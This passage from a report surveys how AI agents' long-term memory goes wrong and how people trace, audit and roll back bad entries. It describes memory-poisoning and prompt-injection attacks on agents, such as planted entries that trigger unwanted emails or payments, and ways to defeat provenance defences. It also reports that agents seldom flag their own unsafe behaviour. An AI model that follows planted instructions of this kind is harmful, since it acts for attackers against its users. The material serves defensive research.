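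### How MemLineage passes distrust along

MEMIR connects a claim to the text beneath it, but entry C is two steps further from the email than A is. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, follow such chains. Their aim is to stop planted entries from triggering sensitive actions such as payments, even after the agent has rewritten them several times. MemLineage works in four steps:

1. When the agent writes an entry, the software records its author, its time, its parents, a trust level, a hash of the original source and a hash of the text the model had in front of it. The author's private key signs all of this, and the entry goes into a Merkle log.
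2. The software adds the entry to a lineage graph, with an arrow from each parent. A weight between 0 and 1 on each arrow estimates how much that parent influenced the entry.
3. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log. It drops entries that fail and labels the rest with their trust level.
4. Before a sensitive action, a gate reads the labels of the entries behind it. Depending on the settings, it can refuse an action that rests on distrusted entries, ask the user, remove those entries and let the agent try again, or replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source.

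Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. An entry e takes its level from its parents q by the rule

trust(e) = max { trust(q) : w(q, e) > θ }

where w is the weight of the arrow and θ is a threshold. An arrow above the threshold is called strong. The entry therefore gets the level of its least trusted strong parent, and if it has no strong parent, it gets level 0.

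Ouyang and Hou prove that if a source is distrusted (level 2 or 3) and every arrow on a path from it to an entry is strong, then the entry is distrusted too. The proof goes one arrow at a time. The rule takes a maximum that includes the level of any distrusted strong parent, so the result can't be lower than that parent's level. The theorem is correct, but the protection also depends on the weights being right, which the theorem doesn't establish.

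Ouyang and Hou propose three ways to set the weights. The first and simplest gives weight 1 to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the entry. This misses few parents but also counts entries that had no influence. The second uses another language model to score each candidate. The third uses the model's internal attention values, which are not accessible in most commercial models. Ouyang and Hou have not yet measured the accuracy of this third method.

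Suppose a judging model becomes less certain with each step. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou tested, the weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% per step. Applied to the wholesaler, this gives:

| Arrow | Weight | Level of the new entry if θ = 0.3 | Level if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to A | 0.90 | 3 | 3 |
| A to B | 0.63 | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 0.44 | 3 | 0 |

With the higher threshold, entry C counts as fully trusted, although it is the rule that delays the reminders. A higher threshold is less strict because it removes more distrust from the graph. After five steps the weight would be 0.22, so even a threshold of 0.3 would remove the label.

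The main experiment tested three scripted attacks on a scripted agent. In the first, an outsider planted an entry without a valid signature. In the second, the planted entry arrived through a legitimate channel. In the third, the agent itself summarised hostile text into memory. All three succeeded with no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. Because the script fixed the weights and the agent's behaviour, the results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice.

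Tests with live models were smaller. GPT-5.3-Codex sent an email it shouldn't have in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini did so in two of ten trials without MemLineage and in none with it, and GPT-5.2 never did so. In six banking tasks with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool outputs, the attack succeeded six times without MemLineage and never with it. The agent completed only two of the six original tasks when suspect payments were refused, but four when the attacker's values were replaced with trusted ones. A write takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem.

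Ouyang and Hou also show that an attack can defeat the default settings if the software never records the untrusted parent or if the parent's weight falls below the threshold. A stricter mode blocks sensitive actions that are based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly.

The trust label would be of limited use to the wholesaler. The customer's email was genuine and would carry the same label as hundreds of other genuine emails from which the agent took correct facts. The list of parents is more useful, because it connects C to the email and could later guide a repair.

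### Fixing authority when the entry is written

Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that an entry's content and lineage are both the wrong basis for deciding whether it may trigger an action, because an attacker can change both. The agent may summarise a hostile page in its own words, which can hide the link to the page. A trusted tool may repeat hostile text, which then appears to come from the tool. An attacker may also plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

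Louck's alternative sets an entry's authority when it is written, based on where the information came from. A monitoring program records the channel through which the information arrived and ignores any self-description in the text. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions. The agent's own entries can inform its decisions but not justify actions, and entries from untrusted sources cannot justify any action with real consequences. Anything derived from untrusted material is also labeled untrusted. The agent can act on such an entry only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action.

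A computer check of a small model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, found no way around this origin rule in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. It found violations when the decision depended instead on content or on a lineage link that an attacker could break. Louck then tested the rule with eight language models. Attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% with a lineage rule modelled on MemLineage, and never with the origin rule. The origin rule allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation.

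The comparison depends on how the lineage rule treats an entry when it finds no untrusted parent. Louck's version trusts the entry, as MemLineage does by default. When Louck reversed that default in a smaller test, attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but attacks through trusted tools stayed at 74%. The reversed rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

Louck's monitor also has to account for a summary's sources. It gives each call's output the lowest trust level among its inputs, which is close to MemLineage's simplest setting. The two designs are therefore more alike than the theorem suggests. When nobody can tell which inputs affected the output, the safe choice is to assume they all did, although this means asking the user more often. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources would be available in practice.

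Louck ran the monitor on top of Mem0, which rewrites entries as it consolidates them, and the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero. The origin labels survived because the monitor kept them in a separate append-only record that Mem0 couldn't rewrite. Provenance stored in an entry's text can be changed or lost when the entry is rewritten.

However, knowing the origin doesn't establish what the user approved. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* points out that a genuine user message can still mislead if the software replays it, changes the order or omits the message that followed. Its method therefore checks the user's complete sequence of messages within a session.

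A gate on actions would also have helped the wholesaler less than expected, because the harm came from reminders that the agent didn't send on time, and on those days there was no action to check. If the wholesaler had treated the change of payment terms itself as an action that needs approval, a clerk would have seen the approval request in March.

### When the record itself is wrong

There is some evidence against relying on an agent's own explanation of why it wrote an entry. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) tested models that exchanged memory as internal states instead of text, and asked the receiving model whether its memory contained another participant's. A Qwen model said yes in 96.1% of answers when it did, but also in 93.9% when the added memory was a copy of its own, and in 1.1% when nothing had been added. The model could report that something had been added but not whose it was. This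 result may not apply to memory stored as written notes.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could remember where information came from. The strongest predictor of a wrong attribution was a reading error, in which the model replaced a word in its input with one of its own. The models' stated certainty poorly predicted whether an attribution was right.

The software around the model should therefore fill in the time, author, source and candidate parents from what it observed. If the model adds a reason, the record should mark it as the model's own account. The wholesaler must also keep the emails, because the source hash in MemLineage's record can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't restore a deleted message.

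Even a complete and honest record leaves entry A wrong. The email is real, the date is right, and the agent did extract the claim from it. A program that checks whether the words "60 days" appear in the email would find them. The error lies in the reading, and someone has to compare the claim with the full sentence to see it. The agent can make this easy by storing the sentence next to the claim:

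> Claim: This customer pays in 60 days.
>
> Source: "Thank you for allowing us 60 days on this order."

A clerk who had never heard of the customer could spot the difference.

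## What can users and operators of today's systems inspect, edit and restore?

A user can compare a claim with its source only if the product displays both. By late 2026, the best-known AI assistants showed users at least part of their stored memory, and all offered some way to delete it, but few let users restore an earlier version. These controls vary by plan and country and can change within months, so any description of them needs a date.

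### What people can see

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. The older is a list of separate saved memories, and the newer is a summary that software keeps rewriting in the background. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, describes the summary that users see as a high-level view. It may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A wrong payment term could therefore influence an answer without appearing in the summary. OpenAI suggests that users ask ChatGPT if they want to know more about a particular area.

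Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Its settings list everything it remembers, organized by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of 22 November 2026. The topics are short files that users can read in full, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explained in August 2026. The same claim may also be stored elsewhere. Each project has its own memory, which Claude can also use in chats outside the project. On paid plans, Claude can search past conversations, and correcting a topic doesn't change the conversation it came from.

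Gemini users can read a list of the instructions they asked it to save. Its Memory feature also generates insights from past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of August 2026, but these seem harder to see. Android Authority, a technology news site, found an unfinished settings entry called "Personal snapshot" in the code of Google's Android app. Tapping it only opens a chat with the question "What do you know about me?", and the user corrects any mistakes by replying. The consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot answers the same question with a summary, according to Microsoft.

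Asking an assistant what it remembers is a weak audit, because the reply is generated text and may omit entries. A clerk at the wholesaler who asked about the customer might be told about the 60-day terms in profile B but not about rule C, which delays the reminders.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, lists its saved memories in a settings pane. It also displays "Memory updated" when a user tells it to remember something, according to Microsoft's help page as of October 2026. Users see this notice while the conversation is fresh in their minds, which is probably the best time to catch a misreading. Claude saves information on sensitive topics such as health only if the user has turned on the setting that allows it, and it gives a similar notice when it does. Neither notice would help at the wholesaler, because nobody was watching when the agent read the customer's email.

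### Editing an entry or only deleting it

Profile B contains a correct address and wrong payment terms. Editing the profile lets a person correct the payment terms and keep the address, which they would lose if they could only delete the whole profile.

Claude users can open a topic and change its text, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. ChatGPT users can type a correction or highlight the part of the summary that is wrong, and some can edit saved memories directly. OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. This suits true facts that a user would rather not hear about, but it could make a false memory harder to notice, because an odd remark in an answer is often the only sign of the error.

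Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether users can edit Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories. In its launch announcement, Microsoft promised that people could view, edit or delete their memories. The help page of October 2026 explains how to delete one memory or all of them, but describes no way to edit one. Copilot itself merges related memories and updates outdated details. If the help page is complete, users can change a memory only by asking Copilot to do it or by deleting the memory and stating the fact again.

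Gemini users can edit or delete the instructions they saved, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. For insights that Gemini draws from past chats, Google advises users to delete the chat. Deleting a long chat because Gemini misread one sentence may also remove the source of many correct insights.

### Deleted claims that come back

Deleting a memory entry often leaves its source in place, so the assistant may learn the same thing again. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory doesn't remove the chat. To remove a claim completely, a user has to look for it in the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If someone turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

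Google gives similar instructions for facts that Gemini found in a connected app such as Gmail. As of March 2026, Google told users to delete every chat that contains the fact and disconnect the app. If users do only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in an old chat or in the app. After a user corrects or deletes the email itself, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories separate from the inferences it makes from chat history. Users can delete those inferences by turning off the chat history setting, but Copilot restores them if the setting is turned back on within 30 days, according to Microsoft's February 2026 guide. This would help someone who changed the setting by mistake, but it would also bring back an error that someone had turned the setting off to remove.

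Claude's recent redesign lets users edit each topic in memory, but deleting a conversation no longer removes the topics derived from it, so users have to remove that content themselves. The older version, which a small number of organisations still had in November 2026, rebuilt a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and the content of deleted conversations dropped out of it.

Neither design would solve the wholesaler's problem. The company has to keep the customer's email because it is a business record. If the clerk deletes entry A and the agent rereads the email, it may well misread it again. A written correction, such as "60 days on the order of 3 March only; all other orders 30 days", is safer than a deletion because the next consolidation can use it. Some products make this hard. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, the clerk would have to add the correction as a new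 memory and rely on the software not to merge it with the old one.

### From an answer back to its source

ChatGPT has the most detailed source display of these assistants. Under a personalised answer, it may list the past chat, saved memory, instruction, file or email that contributed. Depending on the source, the user can open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. OpenAI says the list may not show every factor behind an answer, and shared links to the conversation don't include it.

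When Claude searches past conversations, it cites the original chats and offers to delete them. Anthropic does not describe a similar link from a topic in memory to the conversation that produced it. Without one, a user would have to search for the conversation separately to check a memory entry against the original sentence.

Gemini usually adds the label "Your saved info" to the sources of an answer that used a saved instruction, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. In January 2026, Google promised only that Gemini would "try" to reference or explain what it took from connected apps. The "Try without personalization" control may be more useful. It generates the answer again without past chats, saved instructions or connected apps. If the 60-day terms disappear from the second answer, memory probably supplied them. One comparison doesn't prove this, since a model can give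 different answers to the same question anyway, but anyone can run the test in a few seconds.

All of these displays list sources beneath an answer that somebody is reading, so they don't cover a reminder that hasn't gone out. The makers also don't describe a way to trace an entry to everything it has influenced, so the clerk who finds rule C would still have to look for the nine invoices by hand.

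### Going back to an earlier version

Of these assistants, only ChatGPT has a documented version history, and it covers only part of the memory. In October 2025, TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* reported that people could roll memories back to previous versions. A year later, OpenAI's help page still listed version history as a control for saved memories, on some plans and platforms. The page doesn't specify whether a user restores one memory or the whole list.

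The help page mentions a version history for saved memories but not for the newer summary, where people are more likely to need one. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it finds helpful. If a background rewrite dropped the words "for one order" from the summary, the user could retype them, but the documentation describes no way to restore the earlier text. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, and those who care more about control than convenience have a reason to do so.

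Claude's memory topics have no documented version history. Resetting the memory permanently deletes everything, including project memories. Users can export their memory as a backup, but importing it does not truly restore the original. According to Anthropic's instructions for the experimental import feature, Claude extracts key information from the imported text and may not retain personal details unrelated to work. A user who wants the old wording back would do better to paste it into the topic by hand.

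Anthropic's users had to do something like this in 2026, when the company moved them to the new memory. On its help page on 31 August, Anthropic told people who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory, paste it into Claude and highlight the missing part. The export option was due to disappear on 9 September, so a user who noticed a missing detail within days could recover it, but one who took 120 days to notice, like the wholesaler, could not unless they had already saved a copy.

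Claude's memory has since become easier to recover. In August, turning the feature off for an organisation immediately and permanently deleted every member's entries. By 22 November, turning it off kept the entries but stopped Claude from using them, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. This lets a company stop the use of a suspect memory while it investigates, which previously only individual users could do, with a pause button. However, members can't view or delete their entries in the settings while memory is off, so the company would have to export the entries to examine them.

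### What an administrator can reconstruct

An investigation on 1 July would probably involve the wholesaler's IT administrator as well as the clerk. Ding and colleagues argue that operators of an agent with lasting memory should be able to establish what information the agent held, when it held it and why it acted, and then find and repair anything contaminated. They call this temporal accountability. The two workplace products with detailed documentation provide little of it.

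On Claude's Enterprise plan, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation. It doesn't record individual members' edits to their memory, and owners can't view or change a member's entries in the product, although data exports include them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, actions on memory create no audit log entries, according to Microsoft's answers for administrators from May 2026. Administrators can search, export and delete the stored memories, which are in a hidden folder of each user's mailbox, but they can't restrict what kind of information Copilot adds.

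These administrators could see what an employee's memory contains today, but the logs wouldn't show them what it contained on 3 March. Regular exports would partly fill this gap. A weekly export would give the wholesaler about 17 copies over the 120 days, and comparing consecutive copies would show the week the 60-day terms first appeared. The comparison wouldn't show which message the terms came from, or whether the agent or a person wrote them. As with event sourcing, somebody must also set up the exports before the error occurs.

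Administrators can set chats to expire automatically, but the rule may not cover memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a company's rule to delete chats after three months has no effect on memories. In Claude, an organisation's custom retention period for chats can also apply to memory, in which case it deletes any entry that has not been updated within that period. Because each update restarts the period, entries that the agent keeps updating last longer than those it leaves alone. If the wholesaler had set a 90-day period, entry A would have expired in June unless something had updated it. A customer profile that the agent kept revising would have remained, even with the wrong terms in it.

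### Undo for developers

Companies that build their own agents have more choice, but "rollback" can mean undoing part of a session (one conversation or task with its history), one entry in long-term memory, or the whole memory. Most tools do only one of these. Su and colleagues compared several of these tools before building ChronoMem, which restores the whole memory.

Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session to the point before a chosen request. This restores the session's own state and attached files, but not user-level or application-level data or anything in outside systems. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a similar toolkit, stores each session's history as a list of items, and its pop_item function removes recent ones. Both features are useful in the first minutes after a mistake. On 3 March, a developer watching the agent could have rewound the session to before it read the email. But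 the rewind might not have removed entry A, which was meant to outlast the session.

Memory Bank, a managed service in Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, tracks and restores memory entries individually. It records each edit as a revision, and a developer can restore an earlier revision by giving its identifier. Su and colleagues object that the identifiers are opaque, so a developer has to know which revision to ask for, and that Google has published no evaluation of how the feature affects an agent's behaviour.

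A more basic limit of per-entry history is that it can repair an entry only if an earlier revision was correct. If the agent had first written "60 days for one order" and dropped the last three words in a later rewrite, restoring the first revision would fix the entry. But entry A was wrong from its first version, so someone has to write a correct one. Profile B has the same problem because it contained the 60-day terms from the start. Correcting both would still leave rule C in force.

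Letta stores agent memory as text files under Git, which is more flexible because a developer can restore one file or the whole folder from any commit. A developer can do the same with Claude Code's notes if they were under version control before the error.

| Mechanism | Part of a session | One entry | Whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories | No | Version history on some plans | Not the summary |
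| Claude's topics | No | By hand, from an earlier export | By hand, from an earlier export |
| Gemini's insights, Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories | No | None documented | None documented |
| Rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit | Yes | No | No |
| Sessions in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Recent items | No | No |
| Memory Bank revisions | No | Yes, by identifier | No |
| Memory files in Git, as at Letta | No | Yes, one file at a time | Yes |
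| ChronoMem | No | No | Yes |

Researchers also use "rollback" for operations that have little to do with memory. WebRollback, for example, lets a web-browsing agent return to an earlier page and plan again from there. Git-Context-Controller applies commits, branches and merges to a coding agent's reasoning. These operations may keep an error from reaching long-term memory, but they would not remove one already stored there.

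### Checking a fact before each use

GitHub took a different approach with its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, whose memory is separate from that of Microsoft's assistants of the same name. It stores facts about a code repository with citations of the code that supports them. According to GitHub's documentation, when the agent finds a relevant fact, it checks the citations against the current version of the code and uses the fact only if the code still supports it. Repository owners can review and delete the facts, but the system doesn't depend on their doing so.

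*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a test of this design. GitHub's developers planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations in it. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the false memory. This is a good result for a kind of error that people rarely look for. Among the makers of these products, only GitHub describes routinely comparing memories with their sources.

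The planted errors were fairly easy to expose, though. An agent that checks a citation of nonexistent code can see at once that it is wrong. Entry A's source is a genuine email, and an agent that misread it in March could misread it the same way when checking. The design also benefits from dealing with code, because the agent can read the current version in seconds and that version is the final authority on what the code does. Payment terms may instead depend on a contract, a phone call and two emails that disagree.

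GitHub also explains that it deletes unused facts and preferences after 28 days, and that a successful check and use may restart the count. This removes stale entries, and it should also remove a false fact that keeps failing its check. In an agent that consolidates its memory, the same rule could delete evidence that an investigator would need. The wholesaler's agent last used entry A on 31 March, when it wrote profile B. Under a 28-day rule, A would be gone by the end of April, while B and C stayed in use. An investigator in July would find profile B and rule C but not the entry they came from, unless a write log had kept it.

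### Do people review their memories?

Most of these controls work only if someone opens the settings page, reads the entries and recognises a mistake. User-editable memory goes back at least to Memory Sandbox, a 2023 research interface that displayed a conversation's memory as objects users could inspect, change or delete. Su and colleagues credit it with making memory more transparent, but point out that users had to make every correction by hand.

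In an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, the system had created 96% without the user's request. People are more likely to check a memory if they know it exists, and someone who tells an assistant to remember a fact has some idea of what to look for later. Users would find an entry they hadn't requested only by chance or by reading through the whole list.

Some users presumably never learn that there is a list of saved memories, because memory is on by default in some products. As of late 2026, it is on by default for people with individual Claude accounts and for each member of most organisations created since 31 October. Microsoft 365 Copilot also saves memories by default.

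The makers' help pages explain how to review memories but don't say how many people do, so we can mostly only guess whether users catch errors this way. A more telling measurement would be how many planted errors people notice in their own agent's memory, and how long they take to notice them. The results would probably depend on the type of error. People would spot a wrong home town immediately because they know the right one. A clerk who has never dealt with the customer in entry A would have no reason to doubt that entry. Errors in the agent's rules would be even harder to spot, since few people know offhand how many days their company waits before sending a reminder.

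An agent used at work may have no obvious person to review its memory. Claude's controls are designed for each member to manage their own memory, and owners can't view it. But an agent that handles a shared mailbox belongs to no one in particular, and it writes entries about hundreds of customers. The wholesaler would have to assign someone to review those entries and give them time and access to the original emails.

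### How rare reversal is in research

The gap in products has a counterpart in research. Ding and colleagues coded each of the 435 works in their survey by the stages of memory it deals with, and a work could count towards several stages:

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

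None of the 435 gives a success rate for recovery after memory corruption, or the resources it requires. An operator choosing a rollback tool therefore has little information beyond the description of how it works.

The survey covers only a sample of the research, and it probably overstates how common rollback is in ordinary work on agent memory. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governance, rollback and deletion, including in neighbouring fields such as databases, so the share in ordinary agent-memory research may be below 6%. A second person coded 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the agreement on stages was 0.82. That agreement is high enough to support a gap of this size, even if a few works belong in a different row.

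The share of works dealing with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Rollback alone rose from zero to just under 10%, so most of the growth has been in forgetting and auditing.

The survey also proposes the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which tests whether an agent's memory changed and recovered as it should, whereas most memory benchmarks score the agent's answers. The protocol uses a fixed format for events and for snapshots of the system's state. An agent can answer every question correctly and still fail, for example by keeping a permission that the user has withdrawn.

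In a first pilot, three plain storage designs met 7 of 15 governance obligations, and a local installation of Mem0 met 3. The pilot used a small model with 7 billion parameters and was not an evaluation of commercial products, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would score. It was partly meant to show which governance information current memory software doesn't expose, so a low score can mean that the software handled an entry badly, or only that the test had no access to the information needed to judge it. The difference matters little to the wholesaler's administrator, who has no record to work from on 1 July in either case.

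## How is a slow error found, and how is its first entry located?

Even a complete write log would be of little use to the wholesaler until someone noticed that reminders were going out late. Noticing this requires a comparison with something outside the memory, such as an invoice, a test question or a clerk's knowledge of the customer. Someone then has to trace a late reminder back to entry A, which requires old versions, provenance or a way to run the agent again.

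### Why slow errors set off no alarm

Most alarms react to sudden changes or to content that looks suspicious. Entry A was one ordinary sentence among the 21 lines the agent added that day, and it came from a genuine email. Its effects were also scattered over several months. If the wholesaler sent 900 reminders between March and July and nine of them went out 30 days late, the average delay rose by 0.3 days, which few people would notice on a chart.

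Other errors build up gradually, with each rewrite making the memory slightly worse. An alarm that compares each day's memory with the previous day's measures only the small daily change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that, in simulated robots, detectors caught almost no drift below a certain strength and almost all drift above it. Changing the detector moved this sharp cut-off but didn't remove it. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) found that gradual changes took longest to detect, and the method in *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) missed gradual changes more often than sudden ones. None of these studies involved agent memory, which is probably harder to monitor because a collection of notes has no single number to track.

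### Agents rarely question what they remember

Using the agent to detect slow errors would take little extra compute, since it already reads the new evidence. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice that a remembered fact has expired. In one scenario, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer it.

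They wrote 400 such cases and placed the remarks in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half the cases the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as a new home, and in the rest a change in one fact undermined another, as with the broken leg. They then tested each case with three questions. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second assumed that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the daily ride. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, that mentioned neither remark.

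| Model and type of case | Asked directly | Old fact assumed | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, same fact | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, knock-on change | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the ordinary models and memory products, at 55.2% overall. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The gap between the columns matters more for detection, because people at work mostly ask questions that assume the stored fact is true. A clerk who tells the agent to schedule reminders under the customer's 60-day terms will probably get a schedule and no warning.

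Memory software didn't solve the problem of outdated entries. When new evidence arrived, the three entries that the product LightMem retrieved as the closest matches included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. A prototype by Chao and colleagues did much better by checking which older entries the new evidence undermines when saving it. The prototype raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the model still failed more than half of the ordinary requests.

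An agent can catch an error in its memory only if it has something to check the memory against. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal test in which researchers altered entries by hand during tasks that an agent had otherwise completed. The agent often caught changes made midway, when it could compare them with the evidence it had gathered. It accepted a plan altered at the start, and it never recovered when a fact was altered after the conversation containing it had been cleared. The test gives no rates, but the wholesaler's agent faces the last case every morning unless it goes back to the email.

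### Testing the memory at intervals

Success on everyday tasks is weak evidence that the memory is sound. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had assistants help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits and experiences that could come out along the way. The assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks with or without a memory. When a model tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what three of the memory systems had stored, it scored about 0.6 out of 1 when given the whole store and about 0.5 when limited to the systems' own search.

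Accuracy on memory questions is a better measure, but a single total can hide which kind of error a system makes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short histories containing valid updates, rumours and distractions. Graphiti and LangMem had similar totals (62.5% and 65.2%), but Graphiti did better on earlier values (96% against 68%) and LangMem on current ones (80% against 66%). An operator who saw only the totals wouldn't know whether to look for outdated entries or lost history.

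Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues' experiment used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. One round of consolidation lowered average accuracy from 58.5% to 55.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs, but the model then failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Rechecking individual puzzles that the model used to solve would have revealed the problem much earlier than tracking the average.

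The choice of baseline also affects whether a check detects a slow error. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own memory in a related test, its accuracy rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. A comparison with the no-memory score would still have shown a benefit, although more than half of the gain had been lost.

A simple chart of errors over time can also make memory appear responsible for errors that have another cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the American energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated both for this agent and for one with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

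Their remedy was to save a snapshot of the memory every 200 messages and test each snapshot with the same 40 requests. The agent couldn't write to memory during the test, and a copy without memory answered the same requests. They attributed a failure to memory only if the copy answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved entry. The failure rate still rose with the amount stored, reaching 30% to 50% in some designs. They had picked requests that tended to cause trouble, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday rates. In a separate test of agents that use files and credentials, no agent flagged its own unsafe behaviour.

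They also built a monitor that examines the retrieved entries before the agent replies. It caught 97% and 98% of the failures in two simulated offices, but its combined scores imply that only about half of its warnings were correct, so someone would have to sort out the false ones.

The wholesaler could run the same 40 questions on each weekly snapshot, for a total of about 680 runs over the 17 weeks, or twice that if it also runs them on a copy without memory. However, the questions may miss this customer. If the wholesaler has 400 customers and the questions cover 40 of them, the chance of including this one is one in ten.

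### Following the trail back

Once someone has noticed a late reminder, the easiest way to find entry A is to follow the recorded parents back from rule C, but many memory systems don't keep enough information to do this. Ding and Wu tested six systems on where claims came from and whether they had been accepted, and accuracy ranged from 17.7% to 64.5%. The same model scored 66.1% when given the full conversation, so the loss ranged from very little of the needed information in the best systems to most of it in the worst. In 20 of Mem0's 27 errors, the source was missing from the retrieved memory.

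In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can locate an error when the software logs its operations. They added detailed logging to four memory systems and had annotators locate the fault behind 160 wrong answers. They defined the fault as the earliest operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, provided that everything after it worked properly. GPT-5.4 found it in 19% of cases when it read the log in one pass, in 38% when it moved through a graph of the operations, and in 46% when it could search the log. Searching also used the fewest resources, at about 300,000 tokens and one minute per case.

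A success rate below half is still useful if a person can check each suggestion against its source. However, the model received the correct answer along with the log, and an investigator may not know that answer yet.

### Removing one entry and running the task again

When the provenance record is missing, an operator can test entries by removing them. Zhang and colleagues removed one stored procedure from a shopping agent's memory, and the agent's success rate rose because the procedure had kept it clicking through pages of results instead of buying.

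Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, a method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, turn this into a systematic audit for planted entries:

1. The operator collects harmful events, each with the request, the bad output and the entries that the agent retrieved.
2. The software removes one retrieved entry, runs the request again and records whether the harm disappears. It then puts the entry back and tries the next.
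3. It links entries with similar meanings and uses a small language model to estimate how strongly each one contradicts its neighbours.
4. It combines both scores, ranks the entries and deletes those at the top.

In symbols, the two scores for an entry m are

influence(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

outlier(m) = Σ w(m, n) · sim(m, n)

Here y is the original output, y₋ₘ is the output without m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over m's neighbours n, where w measures contradiction and sim measures similarity. After scaling, influence counts for 60% of the final score.

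In the question-answering test, the planted entries told the agent to shift the answer letter whenever a question contained the word "food". The table gives the share of attacked questions that the agent still got wrong:

| Planted share of the memory | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| After it, 10% planted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After it, 20% planted | 0% | 0% | 0% (10% in the main results) |
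| After it, 25% planted | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| After it, 50% planted | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Up to 20%, the audit fully restored correct behaviour, apart from the conflicting figure for DeepSeek. Deleting the same number of entries at random barely helped, so the improvement came from the ranking. But the result depends on the weighting. With influence at 40% or 80% of the score instead of 60%, between 19% and 34% of the attacked questions still went wrong at the 20% level. An operator with a different memory and a different error wouldn't know the best weighting in advance.

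The audit also requires an observed harm that can be replayed, so it can't find an error that nobody has noticed. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes a similar comparison at the time of use, continuing the task once with a retrieved entry intact and once with it neutralised.

### When much of the memory shares the error

Both scores fail when bad entries support one another. At the wholesaler, removing either A or B leaves rule C in force, so the reminder is still late and the removed entry's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. If the operator removes C, the agent can still read the 60-day terms in B, so the reminder is probably still late. All three entries would then score zero, although together they cause the problem. Testing combinations would expose them, but ten retrieved entries make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

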